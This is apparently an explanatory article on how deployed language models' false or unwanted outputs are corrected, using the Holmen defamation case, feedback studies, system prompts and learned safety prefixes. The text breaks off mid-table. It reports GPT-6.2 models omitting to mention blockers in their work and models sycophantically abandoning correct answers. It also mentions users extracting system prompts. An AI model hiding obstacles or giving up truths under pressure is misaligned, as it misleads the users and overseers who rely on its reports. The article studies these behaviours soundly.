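# Correcting specific unacceptable outputs of deployed language models trained by reinforcement learning

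## What it means to correct an output after release

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies release these models inside chatbots, search engines and office software, usually after a late stage of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and trains it to favour the kinds that score well. Released models still produce text that is false, harmful or unwanted, and someone then asks for a correction. The party that can act on the request may be the user (the person in the conversation), the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) or the developer (the company that trains it). With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both operator and developer.

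A Norwegian case illustrates how many things the word "correct" can mean. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to a complaint that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed with Norway's data protection authority. The answer included his real home town and number of sons, so a neighbour who read it would have recognised him. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

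OpenAI could instead have deleted the text from the saved conversation, or made sure that Holmen, or anyone at all, never got such an answer again. noyb asked the authority to order a deletion and to make OpenAI "fine-tune" the model, that is, train it further on a small set of examples, until its answers about Holmen were accurate.

Deleting an output is a different task from preventing unacceptable outputs in future conversations. Deletion removes one text but not its copies. noyb's complaint prints the answer nearly in full, and Fortune (2025) retold it to a much larger audience. Retiring the model doesn't take back what people have already read. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over answers from Bard, a predecessor of Google's current Gemini model (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI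 Defamation Suit*, 2026).

An *output* is a single text or action that the model produces in response to one input, while a *behaviour* is its tendency to produce outputs of a certain kind across many inputs. People complain about the outputs they see, but they usually want a behaviour changed, and a behaviour is much harder to identify. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that ChatGPT and four other chatbots never produced the murder story when reporters asked them about Holmen. noyb told the reporters that the answer had also appeared in other accounts, but shared no evidence. Holmen had also asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and noyb released only a screenshot of the false answer. It therefore remains unclear whether the answer came from a common fault, a rare one, or one that his earlier messages helped cause.

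### How a deployed model produces an output

Every output depends on the model's *weights* and its *context*. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model is in use; large models have many billions of them. The context is everything the model is given before it answers, including instructions, saved notes, documents and the conversation so far. The model uses both to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The program around the model then picks one token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could plausibly continue with "right", "around" or "back".

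Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early token can determine the direction of the rest of the answer. The text about Holmen introduces him as a man who "gained attention due to a tragic event". After those words, the likely continuations all described tragedies. If a different token had been sampled a few tokens earlier, the answer might have been a harmless invention or a statement that the model had no information about him.

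The same question can get an acceptable answer once and an unacceptable one the next time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that a leading open model, asked three times for one researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong.

Refusals also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label. Some of that came from varying the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token instead of the most likely one. But even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, partly because of tiny differences in how graphics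 chips round numbers and partly because the model that did the labelling was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while those about self-harm hardly varied. Larsen's models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the percentages won't carry over, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) also measured differences in meaning between runs of frontier models, even with the prompt, documents and settings fixed.

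None of this means the model itself is random. In *Dating the Model* (2026), repeated runs gave identical outputs as long as the date stayed the same in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the operator or developer places at the start of the context. If that prompt includes the current date, a user who repeats a question the next day gives the model a different input.

A model produces a given output with some probability, so many corrections make the output rarer without making it impossible. If a false answer comes up once in fifty tries, someone who asks ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. This is one reason The Decoder's failed attempts are weak evidence. The other is that ChatGPT had gained web search since Holmen's conversation, so the reporters were testing a different product.

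### How training set the weights

Developers train a model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. The text contains plenty of errors and half-truths, and almost nothing about most private people. The model can still produce a fluent biography of a private person because it has learned what biographies and crime reports generally look like.

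That is probably what happened to Holmen. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between his name and any murder case, so there was likely no false article for OpenAI to remove from its training data. A model also has no separate record for each person, so a request to "delete the false data" may refer to a record that never existed. OpenAI says its models store no copies of their training text, only weights that reflect its patterns. This is slightly overstated, because models can reproduce some much-copied passages word for word, but it fits this case well enough.

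The developer next trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For tasks with checkable results, such as arithmetic, a program can do the scoring. For most other tasks, the score comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on *preference feedback*, which consists of people's judgements of outputs, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. One person's rating has very little effect on training. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, the *reference model*.

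After training, the developer saves the weights as a *checkpoint* and releases it. Using the model does not change these weights. This is easy to misunderstand because a chatbot will readily apologise for a mistake and promise not to repeat it. The apology is another output, and it stays in the context of that conversation, so the next user gets the same weights. Some products keep notes about a user between conversations, but they place those notes in the context and leave the weights unchanged.

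Conversations can also affect a model's weights, though more slowly. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. A complaint typed into the chat may therefore become one of many training examples for a later checkpoint, with no guarantee that it will affect the answer that prompted it.

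### Where a correction can go

When an ordinary program has a bug, a programmer finds the faulty lines and rewrites them. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on the problem, explained that this fails for language models because developers don't know which of the billions of weights to change. Mitchell said developers could instead work out a small, targeted change to the weights, or leave the weights alone and give the model something like a notebook of corrections to consult when the topic comes up.

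Developers can correct an unacceptable output by changing the model or by changing what surrounds it. In a deployed product, they can make these changes in four places.

| Place | What changes | Who can reach it | Whose outputs change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The context of one exchange | User | That user's, within that conversation |
| Standing instructions | Saved notes or the system prompt | Users for their own account; operators for their product; developers for their own products | Everyone whose context includes the instruction |
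| Filter | A separate program or model that checks inputs or outputs and can block or replace them | Operator and developer | Everyone whose messages pass through it |
| Weights | The model itself | Developer; also operators, if the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning | Everyone who uses the new version |

Corrections further down the table generally reach more people and take more work. A user can object to an output within seconds, but the objection doesn't help anyone else. Changing the model's weights can help everyone, though the person who wants the change usually can't make it.

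Web search counts as a change to the context, since it places web pages there for the model to read. In Holmen's case, OpenAI released a new model with search, and according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), ChatGPT then stopped calling him a murderer. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the search results and how much from the new weights. noyb worried that the falsehood might still be in the model and that search was only hiding it.

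Holmen was a ChatGPT user, but many people whom a chatbot defames have never used it and so have no conversation in which to object. OpenAI accepts requests from them as well. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity, and warns that the company cannot independently investigate disputed facts and may refuse. A successful request only stops certain information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) says only that the company will consider replacing a wrong statement with a right one, in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

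### Four measures of a correction

Researchers who make small changes to models' weights have had to decide how to tell whether a correction worked in their own experiments, and their measures serve just as well for an instruction or a filter. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) sets out three measures that papers still use. *HoReN* (2026) scores each one and takes their geometric mean, so a very poor result on any one sharply lowers the overall score.

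*Reliability* is whether the correction works on the reported case. To test this for Holmen, someone would ask the model his exact question many times, because its answers vary by chance, and count how often it repeats the murder story.

*Generality* (the papers write "generalization") is whether the correction also works on rewordings, such as "Has Holmen ever been in prison?" or "What happened to his sons?", and on the same questions in Norwegian. Before releasing the open model Apertus 1.5, its developers checked whether it would invent lawsuits against private people. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model refused in the vast majority of cases, but that the results varied a great deal with the language and the name. A clean result in English for one name is therefore weak evidence of generality. According to noyb, ChatGPT searches the web when a user asks who someone is. A question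 that mentions Holmen only in passing might not trigger a search.

*Locality* is whether the correction leaves other outputs alone. Mitchell's example was a model that needs to learn that Rishi Sunak is the British prime minister, as he then was. If the weights change too little, the model gives his name only for one exact wording of the question, and if they change too much, it also names him as prime minister of India. The Decoder reported that in an earlier noyb complaint, over a public figure's wrong birth date, OpenAI's position was that it could not suppress the date without suppressing everything else about the person. Suppressing all of it would be a reliable correction with very poor locality. *HoReN* measures locality by comparing the corrected model with the old model, not with the truth, so an unrelated answer that was wrong before and is still wrong in the same way counts as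 a success.

That standard trio omits *durability*, whether the correction lasts, which may matter most to someone in Holmen's position. Developers keep training their models, and this can undo corrections. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 factual changes to Llama 2, an older and fairly small model, and then fine-tuned it on unrelated material. With one editing method, the share of changes that worked fell from 93% to about 50% when the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, and to 24% when it trained all of the model's weights. A correction that depends on web search holds only while the search runs and the model reports the results faithfully.

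A pending American lawsuit suggests what failure on both generality and durability might look like. James Keene, an author and television producer, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges two false summaries in May 2025. One said Keene was serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, though the Wikipedia article did not say this. Another said he was serving life for the murders of three women. In June 2026, long after Keene says he had told Google about the errors, a summary allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, and the complaint dates further false claims to late September. No court has tested these allegations. If they are right, neither access to the web nor notice to Google stopped the false claims.

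Public records seldom settle such questions. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the reported responses to thousands of AI incidents and cautioned that a report of a response does not prove that anyone carried it out or that it worked. Holmen's complaint has not produced an answer either. About 20 months after it was filed, noyb still listed it as pending, with the Irish data protection authority now leading the case.

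## Correcting an output within the conversation

A user who gets a bad answer can respond within seconds, whereas a complaint to a regulator can take years. The user can stop the output, regenerate it, edit the question, say that the answer is wrong, explain what is wrong with it, or supply the right answer. These actions either change the context or generate a new output from the same context, so their effect normally ends with the conversation. Like deletion, they do not take back what the user has already read or change copies made elsewhere.

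### Stopping, regenerating and editing

Stopping a response ends token sampling, which is useful when the answer has plainly gone wrong in its first lines. But the user has already read those lines, and they may stay in the context for the next reply. Only a filter that checks text before display can keep them from the user.

Regenerating samples a new answer from the same context, so it works well on rare faults and poorly on common ones. If a false answer comes up in 49 tries out of 50, twenty regenerations have a one-in-three chance of producing anything else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that sampling again may produce a different answer but does not direct the model toward its error.

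In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and kept 81 wrong answers that persisted after one request to answer again. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Regeneration should work better on errors in general, since Tran chose these because they persisted. But a user who has already seen the same wrong answer twice is probably dealing with a persistent error.

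One advantage of editing the question over replying to the wrong answer is that, in most chat products, editing removes that answer from the context. The conversation restarts from the edited message, whereas a reply leaves the wrong answer in place to influence the model's next output. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found harmful effects from the model's earlier replies in about 14% of conversation turns, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Most often, the model kept the content or style of its earlier reply even though the user had tried to correct it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) claims that when a user reveals a task bit by bit, the model's earlier replies make it less likely, on average, to get the task right. It cites experiments in which leaving those replies out recovered much of the lost accuracy.

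In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed, and the assistant adds the causes but keeps the upbeat boardroom tone. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 54% of tasks when it got all the information at once, and at 43% when an ambiguous request came first and the clarification later. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at 62% and 46%. Traces of the first interpretation were most common in code, where an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program.

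Telling the model to disregard its earlier answers is a poor substitute for removing them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports that when a small model that answers questions about videos was told to do this, its accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.7%. So if the fault lay in the question, it is usually better for the user to rewrite it. If the model lacks a fact, rewording the question won't help unless the new wording includes that fact.

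### What each kind of feedback adds

A reply makes more sense when the user wants to keep most of the answer and fix one thing. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such replies help and how much the benefit depends on what they contain.

They took 500 difficult questions, largely about software and mathematics, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four corrupted versions of each answer. One swapped a cause with its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number with a wrong one, and one reversed a piece of logic. In their example of an omission, a database command meant to delete inactive users is missing its condition, so it would delete all users. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each corrupted answer, in the style of a hurried user. The first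 explained how to fix the error, the second only pointed to the problem, and the third was just "Wrong."

Gemini 3 Flash itself and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers. For comparison, each model also revised them with no comment, only an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether the planted error was gone.

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
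|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The Qwen3-8B figures above come from the paper's tables. Its text gives 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix, but the gain is more than 30 percentage points in both. The middle two rows come from a smaller sample of 400 corrupted answers.

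The larger model fixed most errors without any hint, so there was little room for a bare "Wrong" to improve the results. For swapped causes and effects, this feedback lowered the share of errors fixed from 84.8% to 79.6%. The high baseline probably overstates how well the model corrects errors, because it had planted the errors itself and was revising another model's answer, so it had no mistaken reasoning of its own to give up.

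Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, excluding those about personal taste, such as one from a user who wanted a vegan recipe but hadn't asked for one. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues when given the complaint and 70% without it. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. These figures are much less certain than those for planted errors, because people who checked the automatic scores agreed with them strongly on planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but weakly on real complaints (0.24). A revision could also count as a success for following a mistaken complaint.

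Real users tend to give the less helpful kinds of feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reviews studies of chat logs and reports that most of the usable feedback in them is short retries and follow-ups. When users know what is wrong, explaining it explicitly helps a good deal, especially with a small model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models are unreliable judges of corrections. They selected cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the revision made without it did not, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the better one. For planted errors, the judge chose the corrected revision only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, and 80.9% when Qwen3-8B did. For real complaints, the rates were 34% and 54% respectively, though these depend on the same weakly supported scores.

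Style explains part of this. Feedback led to more changes of substance, while revisions made without it more often polished tone or formatting, which the judge tended to favour. But the judge also made more mistakes on errors that models could not fix without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it picked the corrected one in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. An automatic judge is therefore more likely to miss the errors that a person most needs to point out. This is a problem for developers who use models to score corrections or to select users' follow-up messages for training.

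### When good feedback is not enough

Getting a model to give up its own mistake is harder. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4, up to ten attempts at each problem. After every wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had access to the right answer, all the earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A program masked the final answer wherever it appeared in the explanation, so that the tested model had to work it out. The nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

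The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Detailed feedback helped far more than just telling the model that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one Llama 4 model reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than with the bare message. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below the AIME score they would have reached if they had used all the feedback they got. On the science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. On an artificial task, multiplying ordinary digits by the rules of base 16, no model got above 20%.

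Jiang and colleagues then looked at why Claude 3.7 still failed on some problems. Depending on the task and the version of the model, between 63% and 100% of the remaining failures followed clear, accurate feedback. Neither the model's confidence in its first answer, the familiarity of the topic, nor the length of the reasoning predicted which errors would persist, and different models got stuck on different questions. Drawing 25 new answers and discarding those already tried reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

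Because of the masking, this experiment tested the fifth of the user's options, saying what is wrong, but not the sixth, supplying the right answer. Supplying the answer works much better for simple facts. Stating it repaired between 75% and 95% of Tran's 81 stubborn errors, depending on the phrasing. Showing the model a retrieved sentence repaired 67% to 76% if the sentence contained the answer, and at most about one in six if it did not. A user who types the right answer learns nothing from getting it back, but benefits later in the conversation when the model uses the corrected fact in a summary or a calculation.

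Newer models use feedback better, but the gap remains. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models, with a teacher that saw the solution but was not allowed to reveal it. GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics test where the two started almost level, but both left many problems unsolved after several rounds. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 reached 82.8% on a hard mathematics benchmark when it learned whether its answers were correct, but only 74.5% with comments from the weaker GPT-5 mini. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that with one style of prompt, GPT-5 solved fewer puzzles as the feedback became more informative.

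These models are more than a year old, so the remaining gap may well be smaller now. Developers can also train for this skill. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with reinforcement learning on dialogues between a teacher and a student, after which it came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the mathematics test.

### Giving up a correct answer

Users are sometimes wrong, and a model that readily accepts their objections may accept mistaken ones too. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees, without any evidence.

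Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured this together with its useful counterpart. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after each answer the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Suppose that a model first gets a share *a* of the questions right, and that the objection then makes it repair a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandon a share *k* of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by

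(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). The more often a model is right to begin with, the more an objection puts at risk.

One of the models, Qwen3-4B, initially answered 66% of the questions correctly. The objection led it to correct 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandon 13.6% of its right ones, for a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off after 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the net gain disappeared, because it had no room to work through the question again.

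That may also explain why objections helped much more here than in Tran's trivia test. A model can redo a calculation or compare four options again, but thinking longer won't produce a name or date it never learned.

Other small models do much worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, objecting to these models' answers would help only on questions that they get right less than about a quarter of the time.

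Frontier models differ widely in how they respond when a user disagrees with them. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) had six models trace a short program by hand and then had a user disagree. When the user expressed an opposing opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by a margin of 51 points. It usually redid the calculation, and when it did, most of its replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When its reply showed no new calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. Huang and Zhang ran most of the models without extended reasoning, so those models may do better with it.

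The wording of the objection matters too. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that small open models followed the user 14 to 50 points more often when the objection named a specific answer. Naming an answer therefore makes a correction more likely to work, but it also makes the model more likely to accept a wrong answer. A user who isn't sure of the right answer would do better to ask the model to work through the question again than to suggest an answer.

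Developers can try to make models more resistant to pressure, but this often makes them less likely to accept sound corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to keep its correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the model abandoned correct answers 33 points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown real evidence. Training on both skills at once reduced the problem but did not remove it.

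Released models show a similar pattern. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so neither a low nor a high rate is good in itself.

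A model that accepted every correction would be only as accurate as the people correcting it. If Holmen had told ChatGPT that he had never harmed his children, it might well have apologised and agreed. That would have shown very little if ChatGPT would also have agreed with a stranger who insisted that he had harmed them. It also would not have changed what ChatGPT told the next person who asked about Holmen.

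Even within the conversation, an apology is weak evidence that the model has corrected its answer. One of Lee's models began 80% of its replies to the objection with a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers. To find out whether a correction worked, a user has to check the revised answer and then ask a question that depends on the corrected fact.

### When the output is an action

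An *agent* is a model connected to tools, so that its outputs can edit files, run programs or send messages. The incomplete database command in Don-Yehiya's experiment is harmless if a user spots the mistake in a chat, but if an agent has already run it, correcting the text won't restore the lost user records.

Interrupting an agent prevents its next step but doesn't undo the completed ones. This can leave a job half done, with some files moved and others not, so the user needs to check what the agent has already changed before telling it to continue.

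If the agent's software or the user has kept earlier copies of the files, restoring them can reverse many mistakes. But a copy of a project folder can't undo changes to a remote database or someone else's computer. Restoring the files also leaves the context unchanged, which may still describe the undone changes as being in place.

The record of a failed attempt can also do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models as agents and found that all of them were more likely to repeat a failed command when the command and its error message were in the context. Most of the effect came from the command's presence. It can therefore help to return to a point before the failure and add only the lesson learned. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends allowing another attempt when there is new evidence from outside the model, such as a test result, and not just because the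 last attempt failed.

An agent cannot reverse some actions by restoring an earlier state. Once a recipient has read a message, the agent can only send another one, and recovering a mistaken payment may depend on whoever received it. The user's most dependable protection is to require approval before the agent takes such actions.

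## Saved preferences, system prompts and learned prefixes

A correction typed into a chat usually affects only that chat. To make it last without changing the weights, someone has to add it to the context of later conversations. Users can do this with saved preferences, and operators and developers can do it with a system prompt. Researchers have also trained prefixes, which sit in the same place as a system prompt but consist of numbers that don't correspond to any words.

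### How saved instructions work

ChatGPT gives users two ways to save a preference. Custom instructions are text that the user writes on a settings page. Memory is a set of notes that the software keeps from earlier chats, such as the fact that the user is vegetarian. The software copies the custom instructions and the notes it selects into the context of a new conversation. A saved note may have no effect because the software doesn't select it or the model doesn't follow it. Mistaken notes persist too, so a user who keeps getting the same odd answer should check the saved notes.

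System prompts can conflict with what users want. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives an order of precedence. No one can override the rules at the top. OpenAI's own instructions come next, then the operator's, then the user's, and finally defaults on matters such as style, which anyone may change. A user can therefore ask for shorter answers, but if an operator has told its shopping assistant to discuss only the shop's products, the assistant should decline a user's request for legal advice.

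OpenAI trains its models to follow this order, but all the instructions reach the model as tokens in one context, and the model can get the order wrong.

### ChatGPT and the em dash

ChatGPT used em dashes so often that many readers came to treat them as a sign of machine-written text. It kept using them even after users told it to stop, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Heise's *Sam Altman* adds that OpenAI knew about the problem but had been unable to solve it.

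In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions. OpenAI confirmed this, but Heise points out that the company did not remove em dashes by default, so users who hadn't saved the instruction still got them. Gizmodo found replies to Altman from users who had saved it and said ChatGPT still produced em dashes, and took the announcement as a sign that a fix for all users remained very hard.

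An instruction to avoid em dashes is hard to follow consistently because it only makes the token less probable, and an em dash could appear in almost any sentence. If the instruction works 99% of the time at each place where the model might otherwise use one, an answer with 50 such places would still contain at least one em dash about 39% of the time. A request to answer in French is much easier to follow because an answer that begins in French tends to continue in French.

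### Long conversations

A model uses a mechanism called *attention* to weigh the tokens already in its context when it computes each new token. A one-line preference at the start of a long conversation competes for attention with thousands of later tokens, most of them unrelated to it.

In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow preferences stated earlier in a conversation. They wrote 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a question that a model could easily answer in a way that violated that preference. They then put unrelated conversation between the two. With no reminder, most of the ten models followed the preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. Better prompts and retrieving the relevant earlier message helped, but performance still fell as conversations grew longer.

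Those models are about two years old, and newer ones probably do much better. The users in the test also stated their preferences in the conversation rather than saving them in an account. But saving a preference only guarantees that it is somewhere in the context. If a model starts to ignore it, the user can repeat it in their next message.

### Fixing a behaviour for every user

A system prompt lets a developer respond to a bad behaviour without waiting for another round of training. OpenAI has used one to stop a model from bringing up goblins, and another to curb flattery by GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model.

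OpenAI similarly used added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, to reduce an unwanted behavior in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026. The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists it among the card's main findings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the instructions substantially reduce these omissions.

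An omission like this is worse than an ordinary mistake, because a user who doesn't know that a file was missing has no reason to object. An instruction is also well suited to fixing it, since the model has already encountered the problem and only has to report facts that are in its context.

System prompts are much less suited to correcting a false story about a private person. OpenAI could in principle add a line to ChatGPT's system prompt saying that Arve Hjalmar Holmen has never been convicted of murder, but that line would take up space in every conversation, and nearly all conversations have nothing to do with him. With thousands of such lines, the prompt would become long and expensive to process, and each line would get less of the model's attention. Users sometimes get chatbots to reveal their system prompts, so the list could also expose the people it was meant to protect.

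### The same model in another product

A system prompt is part of a product, so the same model can behave differently in another product. An operator that builds a coding agent on GPT-6.2 doesn't automatically get the instructions that OpenAI added in Codex, and may need to write its own.

This difference became part of a dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, and 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reported rates of one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

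Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which operators use to connect their own software to the model without the Claude app. The nonprofit replied that its results on the web interface were comparable. If that is right, inactive safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate.

Anthropic's explanation would be worrying even if it were correct. If a business built a voter information service on the developer interface, its users would get answers without those safeguards unless the business added its own. Those users could not easily tell that anything was missing. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, but a change to Copilot alone would not help people who use the same underlying model in another product.

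### Correcting one step of a larger system

Many products divide a task between several model calls, each with its own prompt. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a simulated retail assistant that rewrites the customer's request, makes a plan, chooses a tool and writes the reply. To find the step most responsible for failures, they replaced each step's output with one from a stronger model and measured how far a failure score fell. By this measure, choosing the tool was the weakest step.

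Yoon and Kim then tried to correct that step by adding five examples to its prompt, each with an input, a wrong output and the right one. This made two of the three assistants worse. The failure score rose by 0.24 with GPT-4o mini and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed with Llama 4 Scout. For comparison, GPT-4o mini's average score was 1.87 when it chose the right first action and 4.69 when it chose a wrong one. When they added correction examples to the request-rewriting step instead, all three scores improved, though none of the improvements was statistically significant by itself.

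They suggest that later steps had adapted to the usual mistakes in tool choice, so correcting the mistakes disrupted those steps. Their own results cast some doubt on this. When they bypassed the tool-choosing step and inserted the right action directly, GPT-4o mini's failure score fell by 2.0, so a correct choice did not disrupt the final step. The examples given to Qwen3-32B also came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes, which may be why they did so much harm.

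A handful of examples may simply be a poor way to correct this kind of choice, since they can pull the model toward tools that don't suit the case. Rewriting the step's instructions had almost no effect in either direction. Whatever the cause, an operator who corrects one step needs to test the whole system again, because a fix that looks sensible can make the final result worse.

### Learned prefixes

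The writer of a system prompt has to guess which words will work. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a prefix found by training, called a *safety policy patch*. It is intended for developers who need to fix a released model before the next version is ready.

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. A policy patch consists of 50 extra lists, which the software places before the lists for the user's text. Training leaves the model's own weights unchanged and can give the extra lists any values, including ones that no real token has. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each list contains 4,096 numbers, so the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, equal to 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

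The method needs a second, safer model for the old one to imitate. Ideally, training would find the patch *P* that minimises the average, over many prompts *x*, of

KL( *π*<sub>safe</sub>(· | *x*) ‖ *π*<sub>old</sub>(· | *P*, *x*) ).

Each *π* is a model's probabilities for the next token, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set is from the first. It is zero when the patched old model makes exactly the same predictions as the safer one. Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate this goal using only the text that the safer model writes.

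The patch starts as the numbers that represent an ordinary written instruction to give safe responses, which works better than starting from random numbers. Training then adjusts the patch until the old model assigns a higher probability to answers collected from the safer model on the training prompts.

Next, they pair each safer answer with the old model's answer to the same prompt. Automatic scoring removes pairs in which the answers are about equally safe or the preferred answer is unsafe. A method called *direct preference optimisation* then adjusts the patch to make the safer answer more probable relative to the other one. Imitation alone produced fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, while preference training alone cut toxicity but badly damaged the writing.

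### How well the patches worked

To test for toxicity, Arif and colleagues gave three models text openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. They sampled 25 continuations of each opening and counted how many openings led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | No correction | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
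| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
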